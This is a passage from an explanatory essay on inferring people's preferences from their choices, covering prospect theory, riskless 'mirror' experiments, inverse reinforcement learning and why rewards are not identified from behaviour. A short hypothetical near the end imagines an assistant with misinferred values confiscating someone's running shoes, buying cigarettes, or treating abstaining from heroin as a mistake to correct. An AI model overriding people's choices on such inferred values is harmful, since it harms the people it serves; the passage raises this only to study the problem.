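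Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper got a lower figure in 2010. They asked people in Zurich and Beijing what guaranteed amounts they considered as good as various gambles, then fitted a model that sorts people into types and estimates a curve for each type at the same time. About 20% of people weighted outcomes almost exactly by their probabilities and came close to maximising their average winnings. The rest gave too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones.

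The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hey and Orme judged each person separately and kept expected utility unless that person's noisy answers gave strong evidence against it. Bruhin and colleagues pooled many people's answers, so they could detect smaller departures. They also asked for valuations instead of choices, and people often take different amounts of risk in the two formats.

### Small bets and large ones

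Even when people's choices about small gambles fit expected utility, the fitted curve may be useless for large decisions. The proof of Rabin's theorem, cited earlier in support of Buchak's theory, shows why. Suppose that at every level of wealth Ben would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to him as he gets richer.

Divide his possible wealth into blocks of $110, and give the block just below his present wealth a utility of 110. The top $100 of that block is then worth at most 100. Since he refuses the bet, the next $110 is worth no more than those last $100, so it is also worth at most 100. He would refuse the bet there too, so each further block is worth at most ten elevenths of the one before. Everything above his present wealth adds up to

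100 + 90.9 + 82.6 + … ≤ 1,100.

Going down, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. Nine blocks, or $990, are worth at least

110 + 121 + 133.1 + … ≈ 1,494.

So a loss of $1,000 outweighs any gain, though almost nobody who turns down the small bet would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss for an unlimited prize.

Rabin also gave a version of his argument that answers the objection that nobody knows which bets Ben would refuse as a billionaire. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, and we know nothing about how they would choose above that. Expected utility theory then implies that, with $340,000, they would refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

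James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the axioms don't require utility to depend on total wealth. If Ben's outcomes are the gains and losses from each bet, his refusals at different levels of wealth all count as the same choice, and the argument doesn't apply. They are right, but the utilities then describe changes in wealth, so the same bank balance can have a different utility depending on how Ben reached it.

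### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had proposed something similar in 1979. In their prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is usually what they already have. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and each further dollar matters less in either direction. People also replace probabilities with decision weights. In a revised version from 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical values of

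v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for losses,

with a weight for a gain of probability p of

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

This gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.71. With a slightly different exponent for the weights on losses, the formulas imply these values:

| Gamble | Average result | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|
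| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 |

People whose choices fit these formulas seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern.

The theory also allows people to be cautious about Rabin's small bets without being absurdly cautious about large ones. Someone with these values will risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if the possible gain is at least about $274. The same ratio applies to larger sums, so they will risk $1,000 for a gain of about $2,740. But the theory doesn't determine how much Ben values an income of $60,000 until someone specifies his reference point, and he may see that income as a gain in one year and a loss in the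 next.

### Learning the theory from data

How well a theory predicts people's behaviour depends partly on how predictable that behaviour is. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues took this into account in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), using valuations of simple two-outcome gambles from the Zurich data. Prospect theory achieved about 95% of the largest possible improvement over a simple benchmark, which leaves little room for machine learning to do better on gambles like these.

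Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected people's choices between almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, many times more than earlier experiments. They trained neural networks to find the best utility curve for expected utility, then the best curve and probability weights for prospect theory, and then removed the remaining constraints step by step. Prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility, and the networks did better still when a gamble's value could depend on the alternative to it. A simpler model achieved most of that improvement by combining two utility curves and two sets of probability weights in a mix that varied between pairs.

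Some of what the networks learned was probably participants' carelessness. In *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that Peterson's online participants often picked gambles that were worse in every respect. When the researchers added noise to a network trained on a laboratory experiment, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't been trained on those choices.

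Flexible models also do worse when conditions change. Isaiah Andrews and colleagues, in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared machine learning with expected utility and prospect theory on valuations from many experiments. Machine learning predicted better within an experiment, but the economic theories predicted better when fitted on one experiment and tested on another.

Centaur, described in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025), is the most ambitious of these models. It is a language model from Meta, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. For participants left out of the training data, it predicted choices better than specialised psychological models, including prospect theory, in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well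 after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

Critics doubt that Centaur models how people think. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to always give the same answer. In some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, so it can't have been relying on the task descriptions. It may have been continuing the pattern of each person's earlier choices, which are in the transcript. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole series of choices instead of predicting each next choice from a real person's record, and the results differed systematically from human behaviour. Neither criticism makes the predictions less accurate, but both make it risky to treat Centaur as a stand-in for people in untested situations.

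### What a good prediction leaves open

Someone who prices a 10% chance of $25 at $3.70 may enjoy a small chance of a large prize. Or they may misjudge how small 10% is, or have named a rough figure to save effort. A model can predict the $3.70 equally well in all three cases. An adviser would respect the enjoyment but would want to correct the misjudgment or the rough figure. A model has to include more of the person's errors to predict their behaviour more accurately.

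The models that best predict people's choices are also the hardest to interpret as utility functions. If a gamble's value depends on what someone is comparing it with, as in Peterson's networks, no single number can represent its worth to that person. Centaur gives only the probability of each choice, and fitting a utility function to those probabilities raises the same questions as fitting one to people's actual choices.

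Prediction still matters, because a proposed utility function that can't predict choices even in simple, familiar settings needs other evidence in its favour. The results from Andrews and colleagues suggest that expected utility and prospect theory capture something that stays the same across experiments, though stable habits of error would persist too. Separating these habits from preferences requires an experiment in which one of the answers is certainly wrong.

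### Gambles without risk

Oprea (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. Participants put a price on a set of 100 boxes, of which, for example, 10 contained $25 and 90 were empty. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the "mirror" version, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, a certain $2.50. Pricing the mirror at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake, however people feel about risk.

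The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses about 80% as strong. Participants who showed these patterns strongly in one version tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed them with risk but not without it. Changing how participants stated their prices had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. The similarity was weaker among students playing for five times the money, at 82% and 54%. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing things that have many parts, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as preferences.

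Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to confusion instead. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid. Among the rest, the median participant priced the mirrors correctly and the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. In the whole sample, 21% priced a plainly worse option above a better one, such as 10 boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can also resemble the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks prices at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is too high for a 10% share of $25 and too low for a 90% share.

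In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He argued that the median does not show how lopsided the distribution is. Even among participants who made no errors in training, about three quarters of the wrong prices were wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defended the median, noting that only 3% of participants priced the mirror of the 10% gamble near the mean.

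The cause of the wrong prices matters more than the choice between mean and median. Neither of Oprea's points rules out carelessness, because random answers would be lopsided in the same direction, and people who answer carelessly in one version probably do so in the other. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reported that 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25 under this method, and that their random choices produced most of the riskless pattern.

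In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) objected to the inference rather than the data. Kahneman and Tversky had said that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and had based prospect theory on general features of perception that also operate without risk. Wakker argued that if the patterns do appear in riskless tasks, this supports the theory as a description of behaviour. He and Oprea agree that an adviser should not respect the decision weights.

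Later experiments support the critics on the role of confusion. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested more than 4,000 people on their caution about small gambles and on the common-ratio effect. One experiment followed Oprea's design closely but asked for choices instead of prices, with the amounts set so that someone who cared only about average payouts would pick the safe option half the time. Participants picked it in 78% of the risky tasks and its equivalent in 60% of the riskless ones. With repeated reminders in the instructions that the riskless tasks involved no risk, the figures were 76% and 53%. In another experiment, people who mistook a riskless task for a risky one picked the seemingly safe option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else.

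Even with the reminder, people took the lower payment in 27% of the riskless tasks, but these errors no longer looked much like caution. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that finding the same pattern in riskless tasks is poor evidence that risky choices are mistaken. They don't claim that the risky choices are sound, since their own comprehension checks also missed many of the riskless errors. They also didn't test the fourfold pattern or the extra weight on losses, the patterns Oprea had measured.

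## Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

Most decisions affect what a person can choose later, unlike a choice between two gambles in a laboratory. Someone who runs on a cold morning may dislike running and do it to stay healthy, so an observer could wrongly infer that they enjoy it. Economists and computer scientists have both developed methods for inferring people's wants from long sequences of their actions. These methods can predict behaviour well, but very different wants usually fit the same behaviour, even when the person is fully rational.

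### Ben goes running

Suppose that Ben either runs or rests every Sunday. If he runs, he will be fit the following week, and if he rests, he will be unfit. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has states (fit and unfit), actions (run and rest), and a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In Ben's case these probabilities are all 0 or 1. A reward function r(s, a) gives the utility of each step, and a discount factor β makes later rewards count for less. Ben maximises the expected value of

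r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Let β be 0.9, and suppose that a fit week is worth 10 to Ben and the run itself is worth −8. The fit week comes later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today, and running is worth 1 more than resting. A perfect maximiser would run every Sunday, but real people are less regular, so both fields use the logit rule to convert the difference into a probability. If the noise is 1, Ben runs in 73% of weeks.

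In larger problems the value of an action depends on a long chain of later choices. The soft Bellman equation handles this by defining the value V of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp( [r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] / σ )

The square bracket is the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The rest of the formula combines these values into a smoothed maximum, where σ is the amount of noise. As σ shrinks to zero, V becomes the value of the best action, as in Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s. For Ben, the solution is about 23.1 for a fit week and 13.1 for an unfit one. In an unfit week, running is worth −8 + 0.9 × 23.1 = 12.8 and resting is worth 0.9 × 13.1 = 11.8. The unfit state is worth more than either action because Ben can rest on Sundays when he particularly feels like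 it.

### Two fields, one equation

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economists and computer scientists arrived at this equation separately. In the economists' version, dynamic discrete choice, Ben always picks the best action, but what is best depends partly on his mood, which the observer can't see. John Rust used this approach in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines.

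Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, partly to give machines goals that nobody knew how to write down. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later proposed a way to choose a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Their method picks the least predictable of all the policies that match a person's record on certain measures. The result is the same as if the person received a bonus for being unpredictable. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that this model and the economists' model give identical choice probabilities once their units match, so nobody can distinguish them using records of states and actions. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would value unpredictability for its own sake, and the economists' explanation seems more natural for Ben.

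The fields also differ in purpose, since computer scientists mostly want a machine to reproduce skilled behaviour, while economists usually want to know what people would do if something changed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its past offers little evidence of how drivers would respond to lower taxes. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

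### The estimation loop

Ziebart's method usually describes the reward as a weighted sum of features. For Ben, these could be being fit and going for a run. The computer then repeats four steps:

1. Guess a weight for each feature.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation with those weights to get the probability of each action in each state.
3. Use these probabilities to calculate how many runs and fit weeks to expect, discounting later ones.
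4. Compare these totals with Ben's record. Raise the weight of any feature that he has more of than expected, and lower the weight of any that he has less of.

The loop stops when the totals match. Rust's method also solves the equation for each guess, but it searches for the weights that make the observed actions most probable. Both searches find the same weights, because the probability is highest exactly when the totals match. Solving the equation again for every guess is the slow part. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables, so researchers often use neural networks to approximate the solution.

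Suppose the first guess for Ben is 10 for a fit week and −10 for a run. Running then trails resting by 1, and the model predicts that he runs in 27% of weeks. His record shows more runs and more fit weeks than that, so both weights go up. They stop rising when

(weight of a run) + 0.9 × (weight of a fit week) = 1.

The true weights of −8 and 10 satisfy this equation, but so do 1 and 0. The loop's final weights depend on its starting weights.

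### Why the reward is not identified

This happens in every such problem. Take any function h that gives each state a number, called a potential, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Each step now adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the present one. Over a sequence of states, the additions are

[β h(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β [β h(s₂) − h(s₁)] + β² [β h(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

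The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, and only −h(s₀) remains. Ben's state today is the same whatever he does from now on, so every plan changes in value by the same amount and his behaviour stays the same. Here is the calculation for a potential of 10 when he is fit and 0 when he is unfit:

| This week | Action | Next week | Old reward | Discounted potential next week | Minus potential now | New reward |
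|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Run | Fit | 2 | +9 | −10 | 1 |
| Fit | Rest | Unfit | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Unfit | Run | Fit | −8 | +9 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfit | Rest | Unfit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben runs in 73% of weeks under both the old reward and the new one. Under the old reward, he hates running and puts up with it to be fit, while under the new one he enjoys running and doesn't care about fitness.

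Watching Ben for longer doesn't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why with a simple count. Ben has four rewards, one for each action in each state, but his behaviour supplies only two independent numbers, the chance that he runs when fit and the chance that he runs when unfit. In general, one unknown remains for each state. Cao and colleagues also prove that, whatever values an observer assigns to the states, some reward function fits both those values and the observed behaviour.

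Rawat and Rust point out that one fitting reward is always available without any estimation, because using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. This is the new reward in Ben's table, apart from a constant. Like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, it only restates what the agent does.

### Which predictions survive

An observer who can't tell which reward is Ben's can still make some predictions. The table gives three rewards that fit his record. One column shows what happens if someone pays him an amount worth 1 to him for each run. Another shows what happens if a new pill keeps him fit whatever he does.

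| Worth of a fit week | Worth of a run | Runs now | Runs if paid | Runs with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8 | 73% | 88% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 50% |

The payment adds the same amount to a run in every row, and the potentials still cancel. They no longer cancel with the pill, because it changes the transition probabilities. The ambiguity is therefore harmless when the transition probabilities stay the same and only the payoffs change, by an amount the observer knows, or when Ben loses one of his options. This may partly explain a well-known success that Rawat and Rust mention. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment in Mexico and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond to a subsidy for sending children to school.

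The difference in value between two policies in the same environment is also the same whichever row is true. For Ben, always running is worth 10 more than never running. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this fact to estimate how much better one policy is than another, with the logarithm of the observed probabilities in place of the true reward. An adviser could therefore tell Ben how much he would lose by giving up running, but not what the pill would be worth.

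### What can narrow the rewards down

Economists usually settle on one reward by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's study, this anchor action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. If an economist assumed that resting is worth 0 to Ben whether or not he is fit, only the second row of the table would remain. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still fit any pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Their warning matters more in Ben's case, because the anchor would rule out the possibility that he likes being fit. Anchors are easier to defend when people can leave. Peter Lee and colleagues, for example, assumed in a study of serialised fiction that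 readers who quit a story get nothing further from it.

Some machine-learning methods assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. This assumption selects the third row, in which running is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. When each action has only one possible result and some further conditions hold, it fixes the reward up to a constant. Justin Fu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on a simulated four-legged ant. When two of the legs were disabled, an ant trained on the learned reward found a new way to crawl, while one trained by an imitation method failed completely. The assumption suits a robot that should reach a place by any means available, but it fits many people less well because they also care about how they get what they want.

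Further evidence can replace these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant. Ben's behaviour after taking the pill would be enough. So would the behaviour of someone with the same rewards but a β of 0.5, because that person would run in 5% of weeks if the first row were true and 73% if the second were. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition two environments must meet. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if an observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. All these results require the rewards to stay the same across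 environments. That is reasonable for a program, but a person who moves to a new city may come to want different things.

Most of this work also treats the discount factor, β, as known. Even if we were certain that a fit week is worth 10 to Ben, his behaviour would imply that a run is worth −8 to him if β is 0.9 but −4 if β is 0.5. Van der Laan and colleagues take β as given because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions. Researchers usually also assume that people's beliefs about the results of their actions are correct. If Ben wrongly thought that running did nothing for his fitness, his 73% would mean that he enjoys running. Occasionally, researchers can assume what people want and infer their beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances.

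### Routes on Google Maps

The largest published application of these methods is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Barnes, Abueg and colleagues learned a reward for road segments worldwide from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters and about 200 million states. Solving the soft Bellman equation exactly would have been very slow, so they used it only for the ten steps around each point of a trip and assumed the best route from there on. This was faster and slightly more accurate than the full method, perhaps because people also plan the next few turns more carefully than the rest of a journey.

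They reported that the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took 16–24% more often, in relative terms, than with Google's existing system, which chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities, it rose from about 45% to 56%.

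But much of the gain came from parameters that are hard to read as preferences. In the driving tests on nine metropolitan areas, the old system matched 42.7% of trips. A simple reward based on general features of roads, such as distance and surface, raised this to 45.5%, while a separate adjustment for every road segment raised it to 49.3%. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes one such adjustment in Nottingham. Google's map had marked a road as private because of a gate, but the gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly went through. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which corrected the map but isn't evidence of what drivers like. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, some of whom were presumably following its suggestions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will have learned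 some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences.

None of this prevents good predictions, because many different rewards produce the same routes. Suppose the model subtracted a point for every metre that a road climbs and added a point for every metre that it descends. All routes between the same two places have the same net climb, so their scores would all change by the same amount and the best route would stay the best. Altitude acts as a potential here, and the climbs and descents cancel exactly because the model doesn't discount later parts of a trip. The best route would also stay the same for any other destination, and even if some roads closed. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about a study of taxi routes in Shanghai. They say it succeeded because a turn leads to a predictable place and the aim was only to match the observed routes.

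They expect more trouble with self-driving cars. A reward learned from city driving may mix what drivers want with how city traffic responds to them. A car using that reward could drive well in the city but badly in the countryside, where traffic responds differently.

### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Someone may have to decide what to do when several rewards fit the evidence and no more can be collected. Most existing methods treat whichever of these rewards the algorithm happens to find as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes considering every reward that fits and choosing the action or estimate whose worst possible error is smallest.

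One test of the method used a simulated road with three kinds of object, which an imaginary person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true answer was 0.39, but the algorithm had only six pieces of evidence, such as comparisons she had made between other routes. Rewards consistent with that evidence gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while the answer from an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the evidence didn't establish which way Alice would rather steer, and the method's main benefit in this case is showing that uncertainty.

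*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (also 2025), by the same authors, recommends averaging because guarding against the worst case can be too cautious. The value of a plan is a sum of rewards, so the plan with the highest average value across all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour is the best plan for the average reward. The paper derives a formula for that average. It also shows that giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed, and it uses weights that treat all policies alike instead.

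Suppose an assistant has to set Ben's routine after he takes the pill, and only the first two rows of the table are possible. Running loses him 8 a week if the first row is true, and resting loses him a pleasure of 1 a week if the second is. Averaging the two rows equally gives running a reward of −3.5 a week, so he should always rest. Under the worst-case rule, he runs one week in nine, which limits his average loss to 0.89 a week whichever row is true.

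But infinitely many other rewards also fit Ben's record, including 1,000 for a fit week and −899 for a run. Both rules therefore need a limit on how large the rewards can be, and that limit can change the advice. If the assistant also allows that Ben might dislike being fit (−10) and love running (10), the worst-case rule has him run five weeks in nine.

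## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

Every reward that fitted Ben's running record depended on the assumption that he does what is best for him, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes. They underestimate how long a job will take, give in to temptations they had planned to resist, and let irrelevant numbers influence what they pay. If an observer allows for mistakes without knowing what they are, even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits every possible reward function.

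### Four explanations of Ben's habits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person's behaviour using a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and may or may not be rational. The person's policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

Suppose Ben runs every Sunday and smokes every evening, and that resting and not smoking each have a reward of 0. Here are four pairs that predict his behaviour perfectly:

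| Planner | Reward for running | Reward for smoking | What an assistant would do to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 1 | Encourage both |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | −1 | Prevent both |
| Runs and smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Picks the higher reward except when he has a craving | 1 | −1 | Encourage running and help him quit smoking |

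Ben's friends would probably choose the fourth row, but his behaviour doesn't favour it over the others. An observer could construct the first three rows for anyone. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. The second reverses both the sign of the reward and the planner, so the behaviour stays the same. The third attributes all the behaviour to the planner.

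The planner in the third row produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. So for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, and we can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

An assistant that knows nothing about the planner therefore can't guarantee good results. Its regret is the value it loses by not following the best policy for the person's true reward. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If it must choose between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the greatest possible regret is 2, from picking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy has a better worst case.

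Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't separate planners from rewards just by preferring simple explanations, although that preference is enough to get around other no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

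Applying p to R gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn a program for π into any of the first three rows of Ben's table, so these three pairs are always among the simplest. For the first row, the extra code defines a reward of 1 for whatever π does and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs in any other pair also takes very little code, so a person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

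They also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the policy. The fourth row needs an extra fact, that smoking is a craving and running is not, and a full account of a person would need many such facts. For the experiment with social security numbers, the account would have to specify how far each price differed from what the student really thought the product was worth. People also disagree on such facts. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's problem were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

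The result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair, making that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the policy, and support this with informal arguments.

NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews, and one reviewer criticised both assumptions. The reviewer called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, and pointed out that the proof allowed differences in length up to a constant that might be large. The objection about the constant is a good one, because the usual simplicity rule halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. A pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely, so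 two pairs of "comparable" complexity may be far from equally probable. The reviewer found the authors' reply about the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

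The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because even if it is false and the shortest description of Ben's behaviour does use his real wants and cravings, the first three rows would be at most slightly longer than the true pair. Simplicity might then favour the true pair by a few bits, but that number would depend on the programming language, so it would be a poor basis for decisions such as whether to take away someone's cigarettes.

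Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the third row as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three rows, but an observer could get around this by using one row for some situations and another for the rest.

### Why more observation doesn't help

Ben's behaviour after taking the fitness pill would have been useful evidence only because the observer knew how he planned. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the policy π already specifies what Ben would do in every situation, including after taking the pill, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching him.

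The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with a case from physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so a physicist could use either to make predictions. With preferences, the choice matters because people may ask a machine to maximise them. An assistant using the first row of Ben's table would buy him cigarettes, and one using the second would confiscate his running shoes.

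Two plausible accounts of a person's values and mistakes can predict the same behavior but lead to opposite advice. A reader of the post imagined an AI that regards someone's morning coffee as a mistake and helps them drink less. The same AI might regard not taking heroin as a mistake, since people who try it often go on to behave as if they want it.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

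In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough to the truth. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in that assumption are harmless. No errors are harmless if the observer assumes that people always choose the best action. An observer who assumes the logit rule will still learn a reward that gives the correct best policy, provided that the person takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. But the learned reward will rank all policies correctly only if the person does follow the logit rule, although the observer can be wrong about the amount of noise.

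None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although in 2022 they had supposed it would give one.

Ben's running shows why. Suppose his true discount factor is 0.9 and an observer assumes 0.91. The rewards that fit his record then satisfy

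(worth of a run) + 0.91 × (worth of a fit week) = 1.

One of these rewards assigns 1,000 to a fit week and −909 to a run. At Ben's real discount factor, next week's fitness is worth only 900 today, so running appears to leave him 9 worse off, and an assistant using this reward would tell him to rest. The potentials in the previous section cancelled because the observer used the right discount factor. With the wrong one, a small part of each potential remains, and increasing the potential can make that remainder arbitrarily large.

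Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one.

They also prove that nearly identical behaviour can come from nearly opposite rewards. Someone who runs in 50.1% of weeks has a slight preference for running, while someone who runs in 49.9% has a slight preference for resting. The example is little cause for alarm, because confusing these two people would do either of them very little harm. Their rewards count as nearly opposite because the scale doesn't measure how much is at stake.

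Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first prove that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, a very slight difference between a person's behaviour and the assumed model can lead an observer to infer a wildly wrong reward. But the proof relies on the behaviour differing from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

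They then prove that, under further conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The model's error is the divergence between the assumed and actual probabilities of actions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when the evidence favours one reward more sharply. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Under these conditions, halving the model's error halves the bound.

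Hong and colleagues tested whether an observer infers people's goals better when it assumes a more accurate model of how they plan. They used simulated people who overestimated their control over events or were short-sighted, and then ten real people who tried to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was from how they played. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimates steadily improved as its assumed model of their planning was brought closer to how they actually played.

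Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data, which is rarely true, and don't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the single-reward assumption as a limitation and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

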